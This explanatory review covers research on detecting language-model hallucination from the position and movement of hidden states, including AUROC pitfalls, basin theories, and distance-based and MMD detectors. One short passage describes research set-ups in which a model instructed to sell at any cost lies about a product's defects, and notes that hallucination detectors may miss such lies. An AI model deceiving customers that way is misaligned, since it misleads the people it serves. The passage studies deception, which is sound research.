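# Detecting hallucination in language models from the position and movement of their hidden states

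## Hidden states, hallucination and how a detector is scored

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers called hidden states. Language models hallucinate, which means they write fluent statements that nothing in their sources supports, such as a court case that never took place or a figure missing from the document they are summarising. Checking the finished text against an outside source can catch these errors, but it is slow and sometimes impossible. Since at least 2023, researchers have also tried to find signs of hallucination in the hidden states.

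Just as two numbers give a position on a map, a list of 4,000 numbers gives a position in a space of 4,000 dimensions, which researchers call latent space. A response is then a set of points in that space, or a path through them. Invented responses might lie in a different region from sound ones, or follow a different path. If so, a monitor could raise a warning while the model is still writing.

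### The grid of hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and every layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have written. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each vector separately. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, give the step as an equation, which in simplified notation is

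*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ − 1) + *a*(ℓ) + *f*(ℓ)

Here *h*(ℓ) is the token's hidden state after layer ℓ, *a*(ℓ) is the update from attention and *f*(ℓ) is the update from the feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state, multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities for the next token. These probabilities are therefore a function of only the latest token's final hidden state, which is one reason to look at the other hidden states.

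A model produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token after every layer, so the hidden states of a response form a grid with layers up the side and tokens along the bottom. The model in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) has 48 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so an answer of 100 tokens fills 4,800 cells with almost 20 million numbers. A detector has to reduce these to one score. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and the text before it, so the grid fills from left to right, and a monitor can read each column as soon as the model has computed it.

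A location signal is a score computed from where hidden states lie. It may use one cell, such as the last token at a middle layer, or the average of a whole row, and the score may be the distance from a reference set of sound answers. A trajectory signal is a score computed from how hidden states change, so it needs at least two cells. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) describes paths that run up a column, from layer to layer, and paths that run along a row, from token to token. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) follows the final-layer hidden state from the last token of the prompt through the answer. Paths can also be coarser. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) averages the hidden states within each step of a written solution and follows the averages. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) follows hidden states across the turns of a conversation and measures, among other things, how sharply the path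 bends.

A toy example with hidden states of only two numbers shows how location and movement signals differ. Over three layers, token A moves from (1, 1) to (2, 1) to (3, 1), and token B moves from (5, 4) to (3, 4) to (3, 1). A location signal taken at the last layer gives them the same score because they end at the same point, although B took longer steps and changed direction. Token C moves from (1, 9) to (2, 9) to (3, 9). Its steps are identical to A's, so only a location signal can tell them apart.

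Real detectors separate location from movement less cleanly. A change between two layers is one location subtracted from another, so a classifier that receives both hidden states can compute the difference. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) presents LOTUS, a detector that deliberately uses both signals. For each layer, it records the extreme values that each entry of the hidden state reaches across the answer and the extreme changes from that layer to the next. A high score for a trajectory detector is therefore not enough to show that movement carries information that location lacks; showing that requires a comparison with a location detector on the same layers.

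### What counts as a hallucination

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination by the source that the text should be consistent with. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the context supplied to the model. For example, a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, a user asks where the document says they took place, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true but is still a hallucination, because the document does not support it. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with what the model learned in training, and the supplied context can neither support nor refute it. For example, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and the model describes its unique collections.

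A factual error is a claim that does not match the world. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 makes a factual error if, in late 2024, it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. Bang and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the model's training data.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes any factually incorrect content, so the Tokyo answer counts as a hallucination. The narrower definition is also hard to apply, since nobody can search a model's whole training data for each claim. HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data. Sharma and colleagues label an answer as hallucinated when its wording and meaning differ too much from a reference answer, which is closer to a test of factual error.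 Because detectors depend on labels that follow different definitions, two "hallucination detectors" may have learned to detect different things.

Drift is the gradual movement of hidden states away from a reference region, during a long answer or a conversation. It describes the path and passes no verdict on the text. Suppose a conversation begins with a bread recipe, moves on to the chemistry of yeast and ends with the history of brewing, and every answer is correct. The hidden states may have travelled a long way with no error at all. (Lombardo and colleagues use "representational drift" for something else, the mismatch between the coordinates of the middle layers and those of the last one.)

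*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) follows a standard philosophical definition of lying, in which a liar states something they believe to be false and intends the listener to accept it. In one set-up, *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) instructs a model to act as a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost. If such a model has a list of the product's defects and tells the customer there are none, it is lying. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the right one. It describes hallucinations as often "honest mistakes", though it allows that lies could also be classed as a kind of hallucination. The difference probably matters for detection, because a lying model has the right answer available and a hallucinating one often does not. There is therefore little reason to assume that a detector built for one will catch the other.

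### Three families of detector

Geometric scores apply a fixed formula to hidden states. One example is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a reference set, in units of that set's spread. Another is the angle between a token's hidden states at two different layers. These scores need access to hidden states and sometimes a reference set, but the formula itself needs no examples labelled as hallucinated.

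Trained probes are small classifiers that learn from labelled hidden states. The most common kind, logistic regression, converts a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries into a probability. Some probes are slightly larger, such as LOTUS, which reduces each response to 896 numbers and passes them to a random forest of 200 decision trees. A probe's weights normally work only for the model whose hidden states it was trained on.

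The simplest estimates of a model's uncertainty use the probabilities it assigned to its own tokens. Others sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree, or ask the model whether its answer is true. Semantic entropy measures disagreement after grouping the sampled answers by meaning. Kang and colleagues explain that an uncertainty estimate becomes a detector when one sets a threshold and flags every answer above it. Measuring agreement between sampled answers requires only their text, while most of the other methods need token probabilities.

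These families overlap. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty estimators and included Mahalanobis distance among them, although it is a geometric score. In practice, the families differ in the access they need. Anyone who can use a model can collect its text, but only people who have its weights can read its hidden states, and for a commercial model that usually means the company that runs it.

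### AUROC

Most studies score detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated response a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Suppose three hallucinated responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each hallucinated response with each sound one gives nine pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three sound scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two of them. The hallucinated response scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

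AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't determine which threshold to use for flagging responses. The detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.78 regardless of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three hallucinations and flags one sound response. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the third hallucination without flagging any more sound responses.

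AUROC also does not account for how rare hallucinations are. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained probes to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. In one of their test sets, only 265 of 10,985 tokens were such starting points. A simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 there, but its precision (the share of flagged tokens that were starting points) was 0.32, so about two flags in three were false alarms. Its recall (the share of starting points that it flagged) was 0.39. Some studies therefore also report the area under the precision–recall curve, where the chance level equals the share of positive cases. This probe scored 0.33 on that measure, against a chance level of 0.024.

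Pooling answers from many questions can also inflate a detector's AUROC, because the detector can score well just by recognizing which questions are hard. Suppose a model hallucinates in nine of ten answers to a hard question and one of ten answers to an easy one. A detector gives every answer to the hard question 0.9 and every answer to the easy one 0.1. It cannot tell a good answer from a bad one within either question, but with ties counted as half, its AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.90. Sharma and colleagues therefore also compute AUROC within questions, comparing only answers to the same question, where this detector would score 0.5. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an earlier probe called HARP had a pooled AUROC of 0.78 and a within-question AUROC of 0.68 for answers from the model Qwen2.5-7B. LOTUS fell less, from 0.88 to 0.82. On another dataset,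 TyDiQA-GP, HARP's within-question AUROC was slightly higher than its pooled one, so published figures cannot be corrected by subtracting a standard amount.

### Who wrote the text

A detector's score also depends on where the answers came from. In an own-generation test, the monitored model writes the answers that researchers label and score. In a supplied-text test, the model reads answers that someone else wrote, and the detector uses the model's hidden states from that reading.

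A detector can score much higher on ready-made answers than on answers a model generates freely. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested an inter-layer difference probe, a classifier trained on the changes in hidden states between selected layers. The paper calls the probe DRIFT, a name that another detector shares. On the question-answering benchmark HaluEval, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt contained ready-made answers, but only 0.62 on freely generated ones. The correct and hallucinated ready-made answers differed in wording, and the probe could apparently use the wording alone to tell them apart.

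LOTUS uses the other design. Sharma and colleagues had each model write ten answers to every question, labelled those answers and scored the detector on the hidden states of the model that wrote them. This design requires new labels for every new model, which in practice come from automatically comparing its answers with reference answers.

An own-generation test can record hidden states after the model has finished writing. The Geometry of Thought does this by running the whole text through the same model again. Each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the second pass gives the same hidden states as the first, apart from rounding. Agnimo and colleagues recovered token probabilities in the same way for RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents in which human annotators have marked the unsupported passages. They fed each answer back to the model that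 had written it, because the annotations would not have matched new answers.

A dataset classed as "live-generated" can still be a supplied-text test for the model being studied. Hussain and Kantarcioglu class RAGTruth as live generation because its answers came from models responding freely. But Llama-3.3-70B, the main model in PARALLAX, was not one of the six models that wrote those answers, so RAGTruth is a supplied-text test for it.

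Some detectors are designed to use supplied text. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) give a document, a question and a finished answer to a separate "observer" model, which generates no text, and train a probe on the observer's hidden states. The method works on closed commercial models because it doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer. With four different observers, it reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth. When the researchers accidentally fitted the probe at one numerical precision and ran it at another, AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16.

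Gupta and Buscaldi compared self-detection with detection by another model, and found that the other model could match or beat the generating model's own hidden states at locating where a hallucination starts, even when the other model was smaller. The models they tested had at most 7 billion parameters, and one test set contained just 57 starting points, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, much of what these probes detect can be found in the text by any capable model. A supplied-text test can establish this, but it can't show that the generating model's hidden states carry a separate warning signal during generation, because that requires the model under test to have written the answer itself.

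## Theoretical reasons to expect a signal, and limits on it

Nothing in a transformer's design requires the hidden states behind wrong answers to lie in a particular region or follow a particular path. Researchers who expect such a pattern usually start from an analogy with physics, in which a hidden state is like a particle moving through latent space and some regions attract it. If a model has a default state for prompts that contain little information, the hidden states behind invented answers might gather near it.

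### Layers as steps along a path

If *f* stands for a layer's two updates together, the layer equation becomes

*h*(ℓ + 1) = *h*(ℓ) + *f*(*h*(ℓ))

Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer, has the same form. A differential equation gives a velocity at every point. The method takes a short step at that velocity, looks up the velocity at the new point and steps again. If coffee is 60 degrees warmer than the room and loses a tenth of that difference per minute, one-minute steps give differences of 60, 54 and 48.6 degrees. In a transformer, each layer is one step, and depth takes the place of time. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reviews about 200 papers and treats tokens as particles, their hidden states as positions and attention as the force between them.

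The match is exact only in a limit that real models do not reach. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a differential equation by letting the number of layers L grow without bound while each update shrinks in proportion to 1/L. *Flowing Through Layers* (Fein-Ashley, 2025) proves convergence for updates that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the updates at two points differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Under a stronger condition the system also contracts, so neighbouring paths draw together exponentially fast. A theory of hallucination needs some contraction, because contraction would make a region hard to leave. But real models have only about 6 to 100 layers, as Farid notes, and each layer has its own weights. Strictly, an attractor is where paths end up after unlimited time, so the term needs a finite-time replacement here.

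The analogy justifies measuring a path's speed, direction and bending, which requires only the sequence of hidden states, but not borrowing theorems about where paths end. For example, mathematicians have proved that tokens cluster as depth grows in simplified versions of attention. Farid checked this in GPT-2, a small early language model, by measuring how closely the hidden states of a prompt's tokens point in the same direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random weights, the figure rose from 0.19 to 0.80 through the layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. Farid also found that training made the layers of another model family, Pythia, stretch small disturbances more, which is the opposite of contraction, although particular regions could still contract.

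Nor does the equation contain anything that stands for truth. A right answer and a wrong one are both valid paths.

Movement between layers may also add little information beyond position. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that most entries of the hidden state correlate strongly from one layer to the next, and *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites evidence that a linear map can nearly reproduce each layer's states from the previous layer's. A detector that uses position at one layer therefore already has much of the information that adjacent layers could provide. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) also reports that movement does not fully determine what the model is computing.

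### The basin account

*Hallucination Basins* turns the analogy into a specific theory. It averages the hidden states of 1,000 contexts that carry almost no information, such as an empty string or the word "Hello", to get a reference state *μ*(ℓ) at each layer ℓ. The hallucination basin is the ball of radius *r* around this state. The definition also requires that paths entering the ball stay inside it in later layers, and that states inside it give the same output probabilities whatever the context was. A hidden state in the basin has thus lost the information in the question, and the model continues with fluent default text.

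The central theorem concerns trapping. Suppose that every layer in some block shrinks the distance to the reference state by a factor of at most *α*, with *α* below 1:

‖*h*(ℓ + 1) − *μ*(ℓ + 1)‖ ≤ *α* ‖*h*(ℓ) − *μ*(ℓ)‖

A path that enters the basin is then within *α*ᵏ*r* of the reference state after *k* layers. With *α* = 0.8 and *r* = 10, it is within 3.3 after five layers. The only substantive step is assuming that layers contract, and the bound then follows by a short induction.

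A second theorem is meant to justify that assumption. If attention spreads almost evenly over the tokens, it brings in little specific information, and normalisation (rescaling a vector to a standard size) may then shrink the remaining differences. The derived factor is *α* = *N*(1 + *A* + *F*), where *N*, *A* and *F* bound how much normalisation, attention and the feed-forward network can magnify a difference. The proof assumes *N* < 1 and concludes that *α* can be kept below 1. This doesn't follow, because *N* = 0.9 and *A* = *F* = 0.2 give *α* = 1.26. The proof also assumes that the model normalises the running total after every layer, whereas Llama models normalise only the input to each part of a layer. Contraction near the reference state therefore remains a hypothesis to be tested in each model.

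In theory, the signal also depends on the task's answer cardinality, which is the number of valid answers it has. A factual question has one valid answer. In that case, correct hidden states vary with the question while hallucinated ones collapse onto the reference state, so the correct states should be far more spread out. A summary has practically unlimited valid versions, so both kinds of state can vary. Questions about common misconceptions, with roughly two to five candidate answers, are a harder case because the model retrieves a false claim from training just as it retrieves a true one.

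The measured variances fit this verbal argument. Correct states had 1.8 to 10 times the variance of hallucinated states on factual questions, 1.0 to 1.5 times on summaries and 1.2 to 1.4 times on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. The measurements fit the accompanying theorem less well. Under the theorem, the ratio of variances is at least *C* log(|A| + 1), where |A| is the number of valid answers, so for a fixed *C* the lower bound is highest for summaries, where the measured ratios were low. *C* may differ between tasks, but then differences in *C*, rather than in the number of valid answers, would explain the pattern.

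Another of the paper's results is false as stated. The result is that correct states rarely enter the basin if their average distance from its centre is large. But if half of the correct states are at the centre and the other half are very far away, the average distance is large even though half of them are in the basin.

To test for separation, the researchers compared each response's distance from the average correct state with its distance from the average hallucinated state. The AUROCs at the best layer were:

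| Model | MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | HaluEval questions | HaluEval summaries | FEVER (claim checking) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 0.70 | – | – | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.57 | – | – | 0.94 |

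The four small models do better on question answering than on summaries or misconceptions, as the theory predicts. The FEVER results don't fit the theory, since checking a claim also has a single valid answer. The two larger models, tested on 1,000 examples per dataset, reverse the pattern and score highest on misconceptions, where the theory predicts overlap.

The near-perfect scores probably have a simpler cause. The prompt templates for HaluEval and MuSiQue include the answer, which suggests that the model read supplied answers instead of generating its own. The perfect MuSiQue scores also come from layers 1 and 3, before the model has done much processing. As Hussain and Kantarcioglu found, the wording alone may be enough to identify the hallucinations among HaluEval's ready-made answers. The test also replaced the theory's reference state with the average of labelled hallucinations,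 so a high score shows that the two labelled groups have different centres, but not whether anything pulled the hallucinated states in.

The researchers tested for such a pull by pushing hidden states towards the hallucinated average during generation, and reported that the probability of hallucination rose. But unless the paper states otherwise, that probability came from a classifier trained on hidden states, which could register the push itself as hallucination. The generation test used five prompts.

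Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, used a cleaner design that compares different answers to the same prompt. Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 27 prompts produced at least two correct and two hallucinated completions. Asked for the capital of Myanmar, for example, the model sometimes wrote Naypyidaw and sometimes Yangon. Akarlar then copied hidden states between runs of the same prompt. At the most effective layer for each direction, copying a state from a hallucinated run into a correct one made the answer wrong in 87.5% of 24 trials, while the reverse swap corrected 33.3% of hallucinated runs. Akarlar interprets the gap as a sign that hallucination is a basin that is easier to enter than to leave.

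The choice of prompts could produce the same gap. Only 10.4% of plain reruns were correct, so most runs on these prompts would have failed anyway. Akarlar ran control swaps on hallucinated runs but not on correct ones, so we don't know how often a control swap would have made a correct run fail.

### When true and false answers occupy the same region

If a model produces false answers by the same internal process as true ones, and the hidden states of both have the same distribution, then any score computed from those states also has the same distribution for both, whatever formula or classifier produces it. The score's AUROC is therefore 0.5, and more training data cannot raise it.

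Partial overlap sets a ceiling instead. Let *δ* be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference, over all regions of latent space, between the share of hallucinated states and the share of correct states in the region. At any threshold, the share of hallucinations that a detector flags can exceed the share of sound responses that it flags by at most *δ*. It follows that

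AUROC ≤ ½ + *δ* − *δ*²/2

With *δ* = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.68. This ceiling applies only to the states the detector reads, so two answers whose states overlap at one layer might still separate at another. For a trajectory detector, *δ* is the distance between the distributions of whole paths.

With Akarlar's prompts, the only random step is the model's choice of its first token, so the hidden states of the prompt are identical whether the model goes on to answer Naypyidaw or Yangon. A monitor that uses only these states can estimate how often the model will answer a prompt incorrectly, but it can't predict whether a particular answer will be wrong.

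Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for overlap in errors that arise from real associations, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name. They built 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete them. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. They called the error an associated hallucination if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated one otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

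They trained separate probes for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct and 1,000 hallucinated answers. A probe on the last token's final-layer hidden state reached these AUROCs:

| Model | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Answer probability was no better than chance on associated hallucinations (0.49 and 0.46). Agreement among five sampled answers reached 0.62 in both models, so errors that a model makes consistently are a problem for uncertainty estimates too. After refusal training, Llama also refused only 33% of new associated cases, compared with 82% of new unassociated ones.

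Part of this result follows from defining unassociated hallucinations as those that depend less on the name than a typical correct answer does. The definitions do not explain the weak result on associated hallucinations, since the researchers trained a probe specifically to find them. But the overlap is incomplete, because an AUROC of 0.69 requires *δ* to be at least 0.21 by the formula above. A better detector might reveal a larger difference.

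The two kinds of error also resemble the two cases in the basin account. By layer 25 of Llama, the last-token states of unassociated hallucinations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 to one another (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.2 for correct answers and for associated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the wording shared by all the prompts, which dominates the last token's state when little information about the name reaches it. Unassociated hallucinations therefore cluster together, at least on short prompts with a fixed template, while associated hallucinations mix with correct answers.

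The popularity of the subjects affects how much this matters. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated hallucinations, which are harder to detect, made up almost a third of the errors. A benchmark full of obscure people will therefore overstate how well a detector works on the people users mostly ask about.

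### Four things a signal might track

Hallucinations tend to occur together with missing knowledge, unfamiliar subjects and odd phrasing. A detector that responds to any of these can score well without responding to falsehood. To find out which one a score tracks, researchers need cases in which only one is present:

| If the score tracks | it should be high for |
|---|---|
| falsehood | a wrong answer about a famous person, in ordinary wording, when the model has the right answer |
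| lack of knowledge | a lucky guess about a famous person |
| unfamiliar input | a correct answer about an invented company, taken from a supplied document |
| unusual wording | a correct answer to an easy question full of typing errors |

Models give wrong answers despite having the relevant knowledge often enough for researchers to study these errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two candidates and separately asked them about the two facts that decided the choice. In one Claude configuration, about 61% of the wrong choices were on items where the model had answered both fact questions correctly. *HACK* (2025) identified cases of models hallucinating with high certainty despite knowing the answer, so low certainty and missing knowledge are also separate properties. Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations are close to the cases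 that the test for falsehood requires, but the researchers did not check whether the model could have answered correctly.

Testing whether a model knows a fact is hard because its answer can depend on how the question is worded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts knowledge as accessible if the model answers at least one rewording of a question correctly. Among questions that a model answered correctly under some wordings but not others, the median share of correct answers was 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, though a single correct answer may also be luck.

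A probe can seem to predict hallucination when it has mostly learned to recognise categories of prompt. This happened in Akarlar's study, where a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted how often the model would hallucinate, with a correlation of 0.78 across all 61 prompts. But the correlation was −0.05 among prompts about invented subjects alone, and −0.20 among prompts with a false premise.

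Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, controlled for this by comparing probes with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject area. The 784 questions included some about obscure facts from before the models' training cut-off, so that the models would also get questions wrong that were not about recent events. For Qwen3-1.7B, a probe on the hidden state just before the answer predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers, a difference within the noise. On the obscure facts alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse.

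On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, Llama 3.2 3B's probe beat the question-only classifiers by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B's. About 81% of Llama's advantage over always guessing the more common outcome remained when Kazei trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Some models' hidden states therefore contain much more information than the type of question. Lack of knowledge could still explain the whole advantage, because the comparison did not separate lucky guesses from known answers.

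The wording of a statement affects how well a probe can tell whether it is true. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typing errors, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as the text became less typical of the model's training data. Translation also lowered it, even though the translated text was about as predictable to the model as the original. Because the researchers trained new probes for each altered version, the fall shows that true and false statements had become harder to separate, rather than that old probes failed on new text.

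That result shows that odd wording can hide a truth signal. To find out whether it also causes false alarms, researchers could score the same correct answers before and after rewording them, with the same trained detector each time.

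## Experiments on where a response lies in hidden-state space

The simplest location signal is the distance from a new response to a set of responses known to be sound. Ordinary distance works poorly because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. A gap of two units matters much more in a direction where sound responses barely differ than in one where they routinely differ by that much.

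### Distance from a reference set

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

*D*(*h*) = √[(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)]

Here *h* is the hidden state being scored, *μ* is the average of the reference set and *Σ* is its covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each entry and how much each pair of entries varies together. Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated entries with variances 4 and 0.25, and the average is (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(2²/4) = 1 and √(2²/0.25) = 4. Many papers leave out the square root, which changes the scores to 1 and 16 but not their order, so AUROC stays the same.

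*Σ* is hard to estimate for real hidden states. If a hidden state has 4,096 entries, *Σ* contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and researchers often have only a few thousand examples from which to estimate them. If there are fewer examples than entries in the hidden state, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, adapted a relative version of the distance to text generation. They averaged the final-layer hidden states of a text, measured the distance to the model's training examples, and subtracted the distance to a background set of general web text. A text that is unusual in every respect lies far from both sets, so the subtraction cancels much of the distance they share. The result measures how much better the text fits the background set than the training examples.

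The scores were designed to recognise unfamiliar material, and they did that well. For a summarising model trained on BBC articles, the plain distance separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of 0.65, and the relative distance raised this to 0.83. Both scores separated Reddit stories from BBC articles with an AUROC of at least 0.97. Unfamiliarity is related to error, since the model sometimes answered a CNN article with a copyright notice instead of a summary. But a good summary of a CNN article would also get a high score, so a high score doesn't establish that a summary is wrong.

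A robust version first compresses the hidden states to fewer dimensions, then estimates the covariance from the most tightly packed part of the reference set, so that a few bad or unusual examples can't distort it.

All these versions assume the reference set forms a single cluster. *Rainproof* (2022) found that the hidden states of translation models form several clusters. If sound answers cluster around −5 and 5 on some axis, their average is 0, and a response at 0 gets a perfect score even though no sound answer lies near it.

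In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested the plain, relative and robust distances on answers that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B generated for eleven datasets. They used the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves after discarding those with the highest uncertainty scores. Random discarding gives 0 and perfect ordering gives 1. When they averaged the hidden states over a whole response and measured the distance of that average, the ratio was close to zero or negative in most cases. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the distances still did no better than the probability the model had assigned to its answer.

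Computing a distance for every token and then averaging the distances worked better than averaging the hidden states first. Averaging the states first can hide a problem, because tokens at 3 and −3, for example, average to 0, which looks normal. Building the reference set only from answers that had passed a check for correctness also helped. On TruthfulQA and a set of medical questions, this raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3. A useful version of the distance therefore needed labelled correct answers. In most cases the best distances came from middle layers.

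The researchers then trained a regression to combine the relative distances from all layers. How well it performed depended heavily on the task. For Llama on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the regression scored 0.39, answer probability alone scored 0.69, and the two together scored 0.70. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the regression scored 0.50, answer probability 0.41, and the combination 0.82. Agnimo and colleagues also found that the ranking of uncertainty estimators changed substantially from task to task.

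A second reference set can make a distance more specific. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids hand labelling by prompting language models to write both truthful and hallucinated answers. Its score is an answer's distance to the hallucinated set minus its distance to the truthful set. By that formula, a high score means the answer is closer to the truthful set, but the paper treats high scores as indicating hallucination, so anyone reusing the method should check the sign. The hallucinated set is also doubtful, because false answers written on request may resemble lies more than honest mistakes.

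*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) uses the same two distances, to correct and incorrect examples, but measures them on fewer features per token, which would be 252 for a model with 32 layers. A trained calibrator then takes the two distances and the model's own confidence as inputs.

EigenScore, which Kang and colleagues describe in their survey, doesn't need a fixed reference set. It samples several answers to the same question and measures how widely their middle-layer hidden states spread, so the reference for each answer is the model's other answers. This requires generating several answers to every question, and consistent errors are a problem here too.

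### Distance between a prompt and its answer

Many systems retrieve documents and place them in the prompt, which can then act as the reference set. In *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025) proposed that the hidden states of an invented answer should differ more from those of the prompt than the hidden states of a grounded answer do.

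They compared the two sets of tokens using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that doesn't assume a single cluster:

MMD² = *S*(prompt, prompt) + *S*(answer, answer) − 2 *S*(prompt, answer)

Each *S* is an average similarity between pairs of tokens, where identical vectors have similarity 1 and distant vectors near 0. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 within the prompt and 0.7 within the answer. If it is also 0.6 between prompt and answer, MMD² is 0.1. If it is only 0.3 between them, MMD² is 0.7.

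The raw value isn't comparable between texts of different lengths, so the researchers converted it to a score between 0 and 1. They recomputed the statistic 2,048 times with random weights on the tokens, to estimate the values it would take if prompt and answer had the same distribution. The score is roughly the share of these random values that the original value exceeds. The researchers gave neighbouring tokens similar weights because the vectors of neighbouring tokens tend to resemble each other.

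The method does not use whole hidden states. Attention in each layer consists of parallel units called heads, and the researchers scored the output of up to six heads that best separated hallucinated from grounded answers in a labelled sample. This choice made a large difference in places: on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Llama-2-7B scored 0.78 with selected heads and 0.55 with selected whole layers. The AUROCs with selected heads were:

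| Model | RAGTruth questions | RAGTruth summaries | SQuAD | CoQA (conversational questions) | XSum (news summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

(The paper's main results list much higher figures for XSum, but these are the SQuAD figures repeated. The ones above come from its follow-up experiments.)

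The method's strong results are all on short answers. On RAGTruth, which has longer answers, its results were within 0.06 of those from a simple score based on the entropy of the model's token probabilities, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

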